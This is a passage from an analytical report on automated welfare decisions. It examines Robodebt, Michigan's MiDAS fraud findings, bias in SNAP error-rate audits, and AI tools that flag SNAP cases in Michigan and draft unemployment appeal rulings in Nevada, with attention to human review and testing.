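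In early 2017 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging. But the department still allowed averaging, so an employee who followed its instructions would have approved the student's $3,900 debt.

### What happened to the tribunal's rulings

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed federal decisions. Its first tier heard social security cases in private, normally without the department present, and did not publish its rulings. Either side could then ask a higher tier to hear the case again, and that tier usually published its rulings.

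According to the Royal Commission's count, which Kyrou cites, first-tier members questioned the use of averaging to prove a debt in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022. They accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case in around 114 others, so roughly four in five of these decisions questioned the method. Tribunal members could see the error because they compared the debt with the law, while the department's staff compared it with their own procedure.

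On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend. It sent written submissions, but did not answer two of his questions or discuss whether averaging was lawful.

The ruling reached the department's appeals branch, but its head, Elizabeth Bundy, later admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read it (*Official never read key robodebt ruling*, The New Daily, 2023). Her branch listed it in a summary of tribunal cases, noting that there were no grounds for an appeal. Annette Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, received the version with that note by 18 May 2017. She accepted that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring the legal issues that tribunal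 decisions raised. According to Kyrou, the Commission also found that the secretary with a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions was not told about the adverse ones.

In early 2018 Renée Leon, who had taken over from Campbell as head of the Department of Human Services, learned of one of Carney's rulings and asked Musolino whether the department had made an error. Musolino said it had not, because it had relied on the information available at the time. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, Leon later asked more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and Musolino assured her it was.

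The department could have challenged the rulings at the second tier, but its lawyers said the rulings contained no error of law, which was a respectable reason not to. But if the rulings were right, the department should have stopped averaging. Instead it carried on because some tribunal members still accepted the method. In later cases, it also did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling, although its duty of fair dealing in litigation required it to. A recommendation from May 2018 gives another reason for avoiding a challenge, which is that it would have put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes a passage in which the Royal Commission concluded that staying out of the second tier had shielded the Department of Social Services from bad publicity.

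Individual appeals therefore detected the error hundreds of times. Each ruling could correct only one person's debt, while the software kept making the same error for others. Similarly, Meta kept removing a cartoon that someone had wrongly added to its image bank.

### How the scheme continued, and what it cost

A broader check also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the scheme and asked the Department of Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. The department at first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a false explanation that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017, a month after Carney's ruling, the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. Both departments then used the report to answer critics.

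In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution because key parts of the evidence were inadmissible in criminal courts. An independent investigator who relies on the agency for documents can miss an error that a tribunal member found by working through one person's debt.

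The department stopped using averaged income as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of the method did not comply with the law. The change came 32 months after Carney's ruling and almost five years after the first legal warning. In 2020 the government cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts in the outline of its 2023 report.

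Hundreds of thousands of people had received false demands. The government's bill for 2020 came to more than A$1.8 billion, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. An initial class action settlement led to payments of about A$112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission had revealed new evidence, and the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved the new deal on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for it, according to SBS, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each.

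The scheme also could never have made the promised savings, because the department had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

### From a mismatch to a fraud finding in Michigan

Michigan's agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old computer system. Its stated goals included better customer service, more accurate data, and stronger security and privacy, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). Until 7 August 2015, MiDAS also decided fraud cases, some dating back to 2007, without human backup, Government Technology reported.

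A case could start when a claimant's statements conflicted with an employer's records. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire asking about the conflict and whether any false statement had been intentional. If the claimant didn't answer, the system could make a finding of fraud. In *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, a partisan account of a state audit, the Michigan AFL-CIO complained that the messages went to obscure online accounts, often six months or more late. Someone who had found a job by then would have had little reason to log in.

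The agency's arithmetic caused some of the mismatches. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $6,500. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed benefits.

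Michigan's error produced false accusations of fraud as well as false debts like Robodebt's. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which neither a gap between two wage figures nor an unanswered message can establish. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the state had fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars.

The agency collected these penalties itself. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to a legislative estimate in SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The four years probably began before MiDAS did, so the software may not explain all of the growth. Nobody at the agency gave revenue as a reason for automating, but collecting money from mistaken fraud findings gives an agency less reason to look for errors.

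### What the 93 percent figure covers

A 2016 review by the agency and the US Department of Labor found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 MiDAS fraud findings it examined, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from this review. The reviewed cases made up 42 percent of the 53,633 that the system flagged as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. They were cases that the computer had decided alone, not a random sample, so the 93 percent can't be projected onto the rest.

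The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published a fuller count in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. By then the agency had reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period.

| Findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| All unappealed, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
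| All unappealed, with an investigator involved | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed findings | 62,784 | 70% |

If the first 22,427 cases were all among the 40,195 computer-only findings, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the rest. The total is higher than the 53,633 first reported, which suggests that the agency changed how it counted cases. The 70 percent figure summarizes the harm better because it covers all the unappealed findings.

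Some claimants still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Reviewers also reversed findings that depended on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often didn't do, so some of those claimants may have worked while claiming. The agency was also judging its own past conduct, though it had little to gain from overstating its errors.

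The row for investigators, which matters most for the question of human checks, shows a reversal rate of 44 percent, about half that of the computer-only findings. The system may have sent investigators a different mix of cases, so the gap doesn't show how many errors they prevented. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives clearer evidence of what they missed. Of the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement, the agency had reversed 6,872, and 72 percent of those reversals were cases in which it had averaged wages over a quarter. These cases made up about a third of all the findings reviewed in this group. The investigators had let the same faulty practice through thousands of times, presumably because they were following agency practice.

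### Whether appeals detected the errors in Michigan

Appeals clearly detected the fault in Australia and mostly did so in Michigan. A Michigan state audit published in February 2016 found that judges had affirmed fraud in only 8 percent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported from the same audit that judges sided with the agency in only 21 percent of appeals that did not involve fraud. An 8 percent rate is very low for such a serious accusation, although an official used to losing appeals might not have found it remarkable.

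The overturn rate was a better guide to the error rate in Michigan than in Medicare Advantage. Appeals overturned about 92 percent of the fraud findings that people challenged, and the agency later reversed 85 percent of the unappealed findings made by computer alone. When a fault affects nearly every case of a certain kind, the overturn rate depends less on which of those cases people appeal.

Few people appealed. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases from the period that were resolved through appeals, about 7 percent of the total. It later reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. Poor notice was one reason so few people appealed. According to Open Minds, auditors found in April 2016 that the agency had failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Those who did appeal faced a backlog that had grown to more than 26,000 cases by April 2015.

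Appeals could also end without a ruling on the method. One person who attended hearings on behalf of claimants complained to FOX 17 that advocates would travel to a fraud hearing with their documents and learn when they arrived that the case had been dismissed. A dismissal helps the accused worker, but it leaves no explanation that the next claimant can cite or that the people who run the software can use to correct it.

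In Michigan, as in Australia, success on appeal did not by itself change the rule for everyone else. There is much less evidence about what happened inside Michigan's agency. Australian investigators could trace a particular ruling from one official to the next, but there is no comparable record of who in Michigan saw the appeal results or what they thought of them. The agency's losses on appeal may have contributed to the decision to stop automatic fraud findings in August 2015.

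Outside pressure mattered for the people already accused. The agency began its review after federal officials, including Michigan congressman Sander Levin, raised concerns, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. The US Department of Labor disallowed averaging quarterly wages. Bridge Michigan credits Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, with exposing the system's flaws. The governor put him in charge of the agency in 2019. An advocate who handles many appeals can notice a shared cause more easily than a single claimant can.

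### Making a ruling change the rule

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency that now pays Australian benefits identify tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that a new tribunal publish first-tier social security decisions with significant legal conclusions. These proposals address the handling of Carney's ruling, which went no further than the department and the tribunal.

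As Kyrou described it in March 2024, the bill for a replacement tribunal would require the tribunal's president to tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that show up in its cases. It would also let the tribunal force an agency to attend a hearing, and let the president send an important case to a senior panel whose decisions other members must take into account. Kyrou believes the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 if these measures had existed.

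That seems plausible for a fault as widespread as averaging, though he concedes that the department could have avoided a panel decision by offering to settle. An agency can settle with each strong challenger and keep its rule. Publishing decisions doesn't help much either when cases settle before a decision is made. A tribunal could address this by recording the cause of every dispute, including those settled or dismissed, much as Social Security's Appeals Council coded the errors behind its remands. Fifty settlements over averaged income would then be recorded as fifty instances of the same complaint, even if no judge had ruled on it.

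## Random audits and an AI case reader in US food assistance

Income averaging was wrong so often that a few appeals could expose it. Most faults are rarer, and to find them before anybody complains, an agency has to check cases itself. Federal rules require this in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. States decide who qualifies and how much each household gets, and each state must audit a random sample of its cases. In the 2010s these audits produced error rates that the federal government eventually refused to publish. Michigan has now added an AI tool that reads cases before the state pays.

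### How states and federal staff measure errors

Each month, state reviewers draw a random sample of households on SNAP, interview them, and work out what benefit each should have received. States review about 50,000 cases a year, and federal staff at the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) re-review about 25,000 of those, according to the US Department of Agriculture's fact sheet *SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2018). Overpayments and underpayments both count as errors, so one household's overpayment doesn't cancel another's underpayment. Small errors don't count; the threshold was $38 in fiscal 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*.

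FNS combines the two reviews with a regression formula, which appears in eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance*, part of the online edition of federal regulations. For overpayments it is:

y′ = y + b(X − x)

X is the average overpayment per case that the state found in its full sample. In the smaller set of cases that federal staff re-reviewed, x is the state's average and y is the federal average. The slope b is the typical change in the federal finding when the state's finding changes by one dollar. FNS divides the result, y′, by the average benefit to get an overpayment rate, does the same for underpayments, and adds the two rates.

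Suppose a state pays an average benefit of $200 and finds an average overpayment of $11, or 5.5 percent. In the re-reviewed cases, the state found $10 and federal staff found $12, and b is 1.1. The official figure is then 12 + 1.1 × (11 − 10) = $13.10, or 6.55 percent. The formula can only correct for errors that federal reviewers find, so if they had agreed with the state on every case, b would be 1 and the official figure would be the state's own $11.

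A household that the state wrongly turned away isn't receiving SNAP, so it can't appear in this sample. A state could therefore have a low payment error rate while refusing many people who qualify. States draw a separate sample of cases in which they denied, suspended or ended benefits, and USDA publishes the results as the case and procedural error rate. Neither rate measures fraud. Most payment errors are unintentional mistakes by the agency or the household, according to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*.

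### How states biased their own audits

In September 2015, the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that states were skewing the audits. In all eight states its auditors visited, private consultants or internal committees had helped shrink errors that reviewers had already found, before the state reported them to FNS.

Reviewers usually kept looking for something that would offset the error. One reviewer who found that a household had received too much worked with the recipient to identify unclaimed prescription costs. Other reviewers asked for more payslips than usual, hoping that an average over a longer period would bring the income figure closer to the one the state had used. In one case this cut the recorded error from $91 to $74. Income averaging, which had created false debts under Robodebt, here made errors look smaller. In another case, a consultant on a state's review committee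 suggested averaging child support over a longer period and asking about unreported childcare expenses, which reduced the error from $164 to $84.

Checking a finding twice is normally good practice, but reviewers gave the extra scrutiny only to cases where an error had been recorded. Suppose a first review misses ten errors and wrongly records ten others. The mistakes cancel out, and the total is right. If reviewers then recheck only the recorded errors, they can remove the ten false ones but will never find the ten they missed, so the total comes out too low even if everyone is honest. The states' random sampling didn't protect them against this kind of bias.

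Seven of the eight states had hired consultants, and their error rates fell by an average of 55 percent from the year before the hiring to the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38 percent to 1.11 percent. Four of the states received more than $15 million in federal bonuses for accuracy shortly afterwards. FNS objected that the auditors had not documented other possible reasons for the falls. A state is also likely to hire a consultant after an unusually bad year, when its rate might have improved anyway. But records from one state show the effect directly. Its committee reviewed 53 cases with errors in fiscal 2012 and reduced or removed the errors in 16, lowering the state's reported rate from 3.45 percent to 2.91 percent. One state's SNAP director told the auditors that bias was "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money".

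### Why the federal review did not catch it

Federal reviewers almost always agreed with the states. In fiscal 2011 they disagreed on 129 of 20,022 cases, or 0.6 percent. The errors that the inspector general's office analysed for fiscal 2012 averaged $153. Even if each disagreement in 2011 had revealed an error of that size, the regression would have raised the national error rate by only about a third of a percentage point.

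The auditors randomly sampled 60 of these re-reviewed cases from the eight states and found that 27 were poorly supported, questionable or wrong. In ten of the 60, the federal reviewer had accepted an incorrect state finding. One woman's file showed that her uncle gave her $350 to $500 a month, which should have counted as income, but the state left it out and the federal reviewer agreed. The sample is small, but even the lower end of the margin of error for the share of wrongly accepted findings, about 8 percent, is far above 0.6 percent.

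None of the 60 cases had received a full, independent review. Federal staff worked from the documents that states chose to send them, which often left out parts of the case file. If a state reviewer had looked for an expense to offset an error, the file might contain a genuine receipt for that expense but nothing to show why the reviewer had asked for it. A supervisor in one region said managers expected staff to accept the state's finding unless the file already proved it wrong. Another said her reviewers had less experience than the state employees they were checking.

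As a third check, FNS's national office began re-examining samples of the federal reviews in 2009. In fiscal 2012 and 2013, it judged between 21 and 60 percent of them inadequate, depending on the region. It wrote to the regional offices and used the results for training, but did not require a formal plan from them to fix the problem. If it had, the bias in the states' figures might have come to light earlier.

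In 2014 USDA noticed inconsistencies in the states' data. FNS then used an analysis of the data to choose eight states for inspection and found biased practices in all of them, according to *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Fiscal Year 2015 Quality Control Error Rate*, an internal USDA memo from 2016. By May 2016 FNS had visited 21 places and recorded attempts in 17 of them to reduce errors before reporting them. It judged only Idaho free of bias.

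Very low reported error rates turned out to be a warning sign. Eight states reported rates of 1.16 percent or lower for fiscal 2014, according to Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA*. Seven had been clients of the same consulting firm, and federal reviewers later found problems in all eight.

USDA eventually found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies and published no national error rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016. The rate for fiscal 2017 was 6.3 percent, up from 3.66 percent for 2014. USDA attributed the higher figure to better reporting. Some of the increase may have been real, but if errors had not become more common, the old system had missed about two fifths of them.

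The inspector general recommended that FNS consider reviewing the cases itself or paying an unaffiliated third party to do so. In 1987, an expert panel had suggested a federal-only review. FNS replied that a 1989 study had found little difference in quality between the two arrangements and had estimated that a federal-only review would cost the federal government 16 percent more. That study was done before states hired consultants to lower their rates, so it offers little evidence about the problem the auditors found. States still carry out the first review.

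### A law that raises the stakes

Until now the federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under a 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, states with high payment error rates must pay part of it. Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026) sets out the scale:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
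|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

Most states will start paying in October 2027, although a Senate committee has approved a bill to delay this by a year. The national error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent, according to USDA (2026). APHSA, an association of state agencies, counted 36 states that may have to pay in the first year (*Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates*).

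Michigan's error rate that year was 9.89 percent, and the state could face a bill of about $300 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*. By comparison, all states together had earned a little over $220 million in accuracy bonuses between 2004 and the 2015 audit. If competition for those bonuses biased the audits, the new law gives states a much stronger reason to bias them again. USDA says it now examines the states' procedures regularly.

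Michigan's error rate is 0.11 percentage points below the threshold at which it would have to pay 50% more. The Hamilton Project's *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* points out that the error rate is an estimate from a sample, with a margin of error like that of an opinion poll. The average state reviews fewer than a thousand cases, too few to measure a difference of a tenth of a point. A state near a threshold could therefore owe more or less just because of which households were sampled.

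The law also makes some mistakes cost states more than others. Suppose a caseworker can't tell whether a household qualifies for $300 a month. If she wrongly approves it, the $300 counts towards the payment error rate. If she wrongly refuses it, the mistake counts towards a separate rate for denials, which doesn't affect what the state pays. Underpayments count towards the payment error rate too, so a state has a financial incentive to refuse doubtful households but not to underpay eligible ones.

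SNAP had about 5.5 million fewer participants a year after the law passed. Truthout's *SNAP Participation Losses Far Exceed CBO’s Estimates* argues that states are already adding paperwork to protect themselves from the new costs. Moynihan's *How the new Democratic Congress can ensure Americans have enough to eat* also blames the use of the error rate for the drop, but notes that the agriculture secretary credits a stronger economy and less fraud. The law also tightened eligibility, so the drop doesn't show how many eligible people lost benefits because of the error rate.

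The worst-performing states, those with error rates of 13.33 percent or more, get a delay before they have to pay. The Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, which supports cost sharing, recommends that Congress end this exception because it could reward officials for keeping errors high.

### Michigan's AI case reader

Michigan's Department of Health and Human Services has responded partly by checking more cases before it pays. In March 2026 David Knezek, its chief operating officer, told a state Senate subcommittee that employees could review only a relatively small number of cases by hand. He said a new AI tool would help them go through cases line by line and could eventually scan every case. The department told States Newsroom that the tool runs on Google's Vertex AI platform and flags discrepancies, while eligibility staff remain responsible for all decisions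 (*Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026).

If the tool finds before payment that a caseworker has left out a wage, and the caseworker corrects the benefit, the household receives the right amount and the error rate falls because an actual error was fixed. By contrast, the consultants states used in the 2010s changed the records of errors but left the payments uncorrected.

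Knezek said the department had done 17,500 of these reads in three months, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*. In about 1,500 reads, the tool had caught more than $150,000 of "potential payment errors". It isn't clear whether the 1,500 were the cases in which the tool found something or a separate batch. The $150,000 averages less than $9 a case over all 17,500 reads, but $100 a case over 1,500.

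Michigan's error rate gives a rough idea of how much the tool should find. Federal totals imply an average SNAP benefit of about $190 per person per month, so at an error rate of 9.89 percent, a typical case should contain at least $19 of error. If the tool finds $9 of error per case, it would seem to miss more than half. If it finds $100, either the cases are unusually error-prone or many of its flags are false. The comparison is crude, partly because some errors arise only when a household's income changes after it starts receiving benefits. Still, the announcement is consistent with either a tool that misses most errors or one that raises too many false alarms.

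Neither figure shows how many of the potential errors staff confirmed, how many households had their benefits delayed, cut or refused because of a flag, or whether the tool also caught underpayments. If caseworkers carefully rechecked each flagged case, the flags mainly took up staff time, but if they accepted the flags without checking, every false one may have cost a family part of its food budget.

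Knezek also said that the department could target the cases "most likely for fraud". Finding fraud is a different task from finding payment errors, most of which are honest mistakes. MDHHS's *SNAP Payment Error Rate* lists data entry errors, missing documents and misapplied policy among the causes of payment errors. Misapplied policy is the most likely of these to produce systematic errors, and an AI model could easily miss it if its instructions contain the same misreading of the policy.

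### The ACLU of Michigan's objections

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, a civil rights organisation, wrote to the department on 30 July 2026 to ask for records on the tool. Its *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026) argues that the new law encourages states to err on the side of denial and that a tool adopted in response could do the same. The group is particularly worried about complicated cases and applicants with limited English.

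In the letter, the ACLU of Michigan also asks whether the state obtained federal approval. FNS guidance from February 2025 requires states to submit machine-learning tools for review before using them to assess SNAP benefits. The request must describe how the state will monitor accuracy and audit the tool's individual actions when somebody appeals. The ACLU wants to see Michigan's request, if there was one, along with test results, error rates, and instructions to staff on handling flags. It also asks whether caseworkers can see the tool's reasoning or only its output.

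The department's published answers date from March, before the letter. A spokeswoman told States Newsroom that staff make the decisions, that the tool runs in a secure system, and that applicants are told their information may go through "data matching and review processes". These answers address responsibility and privacy but give no evidence that the tool is accurate.

The letter compares the tool with MiDAS. The department promises that staff will decide every case, but that doesn't guarantee correct decisions, because investigators had approved thousands of the MiDAS findings that the state later reversed. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit recipients, told States Newsroom that human reviewers need to know the limits of AI systems to avoid deferring to them.

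### What targeting gains and loses

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims to review in its Targeted Case Review programme. The programme checks claims for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. An employee decides each case, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department says the programme as a whole has already saved £1.7 billion in incorrect payments.

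Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21 percent of reviews identify a payment error. A better way of choosing cases could spare many claimants a review that finds no error. The researchers also said that earlier tools at the department had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The department keeps some of the new model's criteria secret to protect the benefit system, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the model also flags these groups disproportionately.

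An invented example shows the advantage of targeting. Suppose an agency pays 100,000 households and gets 6,000 of the payments wrong. Undeclared wages cause 4,500 of the errors, and a model trained on past reviews has learned to recognise the pattern. It flags 10,000 cases, including all 4,500 of these. The other 1,500 errors come from a misread rule on housing costs. Past reviewers never noticed this mistake, so the training data contain no examples of it, and the model flags none of the affected households. The agency has enough staff to review 1,000 cases, and for simplicity we assume the reviewers recognise every error they see.

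| Cases reviewed | Errors found | Of which from the misread rule | Estimate of the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 60 | 15 | 6%, plus or minus 1.5 points |
| 1,000 flagged | 450 | 0 | None |
| 800 flagged, 200 at random | 372 | 3 | 6%, plus or minus 3.3 points |

The numbers are what the agency could expect on average. Reviewing only flagged cases finds more than seven times as many errors as a random audit. But 45 percent of the reviewed cases contain an error, and the agency cannot work out from that figure that the rate for all households is 6 percent. The agency also won't discover the misread rule, however many flagged cases it reviews. If it then retrains the model on its findings, the model will get better at spotting undeclared wages but not errors involving housing costs.

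If the agency keeps 200 random cases, it misses about a sixth of the errors it would otherwise have found. But it gets a rough estimate of the overall error rate and, by the audit formula given earlier, has about a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one case with the misread rule. A random sample can also show whether a group that the model flags more often really has more errors.

An agency can use one sample instead of two by giving every case some chance of review and a higher chance to cases the model rates as risky. The agency then weights each error by the inverse of its case's chance of selection, so an error in a case with a 1 in 100 chance stands for 100 cases. This works only if no case has a zero chance, and the estimate becomes less stable when a few cases that were unlikely to be selected carry a lot of weight.

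The obvious way to judge the Universal Credit model is by the share of reviews that find an error. If the trial raised that share from 21 to 40 percent, it would be an improvement, because fewer people would go through a pointless review. But the share could rise that much even while a new kind of error spread among claims the model ranked as safe.

Michigan already draws the random samples it would need to test its case reader. If the monthly audit finds an error that was already in the case when the tool read it before payment, either the tool missed the error or staff ignored the flag. Suppose auditors find such errors in 8 percent of the cases the tool read, and staff had confirmed and corrected flagged errors in another 4 percent. The tool could then have missed as many as two thirds of the errors. The sample of denied cases could show whether flags had led staff to refuse people who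 qualified. Auditors would have to reach their own findings before seeing the tool's output, and federal reviewers would need the whole file.

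## AI-drafted unemployment appeals in Nevada and the human sign-off

Michigan's case reader flags possible errors for a caseworker to check, whereas Nevada's unemployment agency has bought a tool that drafts appeal decisions. A state employee called a referee must approve each draft before it takes effect. The safety of this arrangement depends on how well referees notice bad drafts, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of that for Nevada. The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Colorado, which tested a different task, and from studies of people who work with advice from software.

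### From the hearing to the signed ruling

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) started working with Google in September 2023, while pandemic appeals were still pending. Weekly claims had jumped from about 20,000 to 200,000 in 2020, and the appeals backlog had passed 40,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. State officials approved a contract in August 2024. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) put its cost at roughly $1.38 million. By March 2026, the project's total price was $2.6 million, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

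An appeal goes through four steps:

1. The referee holds a hearing by video call, at which all sides give evidence and testimony.
2. Software transcribes the hearing and passes the transcript to the AI model, along with the documents in the case.
3. The model drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim.
4. The referee checks the draft and the law it cites, then signs it or rewrites it.

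Without the tool, the referee goes back through the record, looks up the law and writes the ruling from scratch. If a referee disagrees with a draft, DETR is supposed to investigate the discrepancy, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. A committee was to check for bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), meeting weekly while staff adjusted the model and quarterly after that.

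DETR uses retrieval-augmented generation with a general-purpose model instead of training its own. Software searches a database of Nevada's unemployment law and previous appeals, then gives the model the relevant passages together with the case. The previous appeals should make the drafts more consistent with referees' past decisions. But if referees have misread a rule for years, many of those decisions will be wrong, and the model may repeat the error.

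DETR tested the tool on old appeals and found that it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, told The Nevada Independent that both faults were fixed, but that teaching the AI to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought". Either fault could easily have been systematic. For instance, if the software couldn't open scanned letters, it would have ignored them in every appeal.

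Gizmodo cited a study in which legal research tools built on the same method gave wrong or misleading answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. Those tools date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, but even a very good model can't use a document it never receives.

It isn't entirely clear when referees began to use the tool. In May 2025 Carl Stanfield, DETR's chief information officer, described it to Route Fifty as if it were already in use. Ten months later The Nevada Independent reported that disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch, which was still a few weeks away. DETR does not seem to have published any results since then.

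Claimants' consent isn't required. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll complains that claimants can't opt out and may never learn that software drafted their ruling. Knowing this would also help them find errors, because someone who knows that the tool has skipped documents in the past can check whether the ruling mentions theirs.

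### How much time the tool saves

DETR officials have given different figures for the time savings. The mid-2024 figures below come from The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, the 2025 figures from Stanfield's interview with Route Fifty, and the 2026 figures from The Nevada Independent's later report.

| Date | Writing a decision without AI | AI draft | Referee's review |
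|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 3 hours on average | Within 5 minutes | No figure |
| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

The newest figures are the least favorable to the tool and probably the most realistic. On those figures, a decision that used to take three hours would take 15 to 35 minutes, but one that used to take 10 or 15 minutes could take longer than before. Route Fifty also reported an estimate that the tool had made the process four times faster. That is hard to reconcile with a cut from three hours to five minutes, which would be 36 times faster, unless the estimate also covers other parts of the appeal.

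Stanfield also said that the backlog was "pretty much caught up" by May 2025. The tool can't have contributed much to this, because Sewell had told Gizmodo in 2024, before the launch, that the backlog was already below 5,000.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants, told Gizmodo that the state would get its time savings only if the review was "very cursory". That seems too strong for long cases, where half an hour of careful checking is still much quicker than three hours of writing. Her concern is stronger when it comes to how much a referee can check in that half hour. Hearings can last up to five hours, and at ordinary speaking and reading speeds, the transcript of one that long would run to about 45,000 words and take three hours to read. A referee who spends 30 minutes on the draft has to compare it with what they remember of the hearing, perhaps looking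 up a few passages.

### What the 90 percent requirement can hide

DETR's contract with Google required the tool to have a 90 percent success rate, measured by how often state workers judged its decisions correct. The department wants the true accuracy to be a bit higher. A single overall score can hide systematic errors in two ways, as a hypothetical test on 1,000 old appeals shows.

| Subject of the appeal | Appeals | Drafts that staff judge correct | Drafts that are correct in law |
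|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal for misconduct | 500 | 470 | 470 |
| Resignation for most reasons | 400 | 380 | 380 |
| Resignation over unsafe work | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Appeal filed late | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 910 | 860 |

The tool passes with 91 percent even though it gets four out of five late appeals wrong, because there are too few late appeals to pull the total below 90. Breaking the score down by subject would reveal this. The errors in unsafe-work cases are worse, since no breakdown would reveal them. The staff misread the rule in the same way as the tool, so they count 50 wrong drafts as correct, and everyone who resigned over unsafe work gets a wrong ruling.

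If the testers grade the tool on old appeals against the referees' original rulings, it gains a point for repeating a referee's mistake and loses one for avoiding it. The tool also searches previous appeals, so unless DETR removed the test cases from the database, the model could have found the rulings there, which would inflate its score.

The precision of a score also depends on how many cases the testers used. Gizmodo reported that DETR had run dozens of tests before it signed the contract. If a tool gets 45 of 50 test cases right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent.

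### A better acceptance test

A more informative test would use a random sample of recent appeals that are not in the tool's database, plus extra cases on rare subjects. Two referees would decide each appeal separately, without seeing the AI's draft. The test would also show how often referees agree with each other. If they agree on 85 percent of appeals, but the tool scores 90 percent with staff who have seen its drafts, the drafts have probably influenced those staff.

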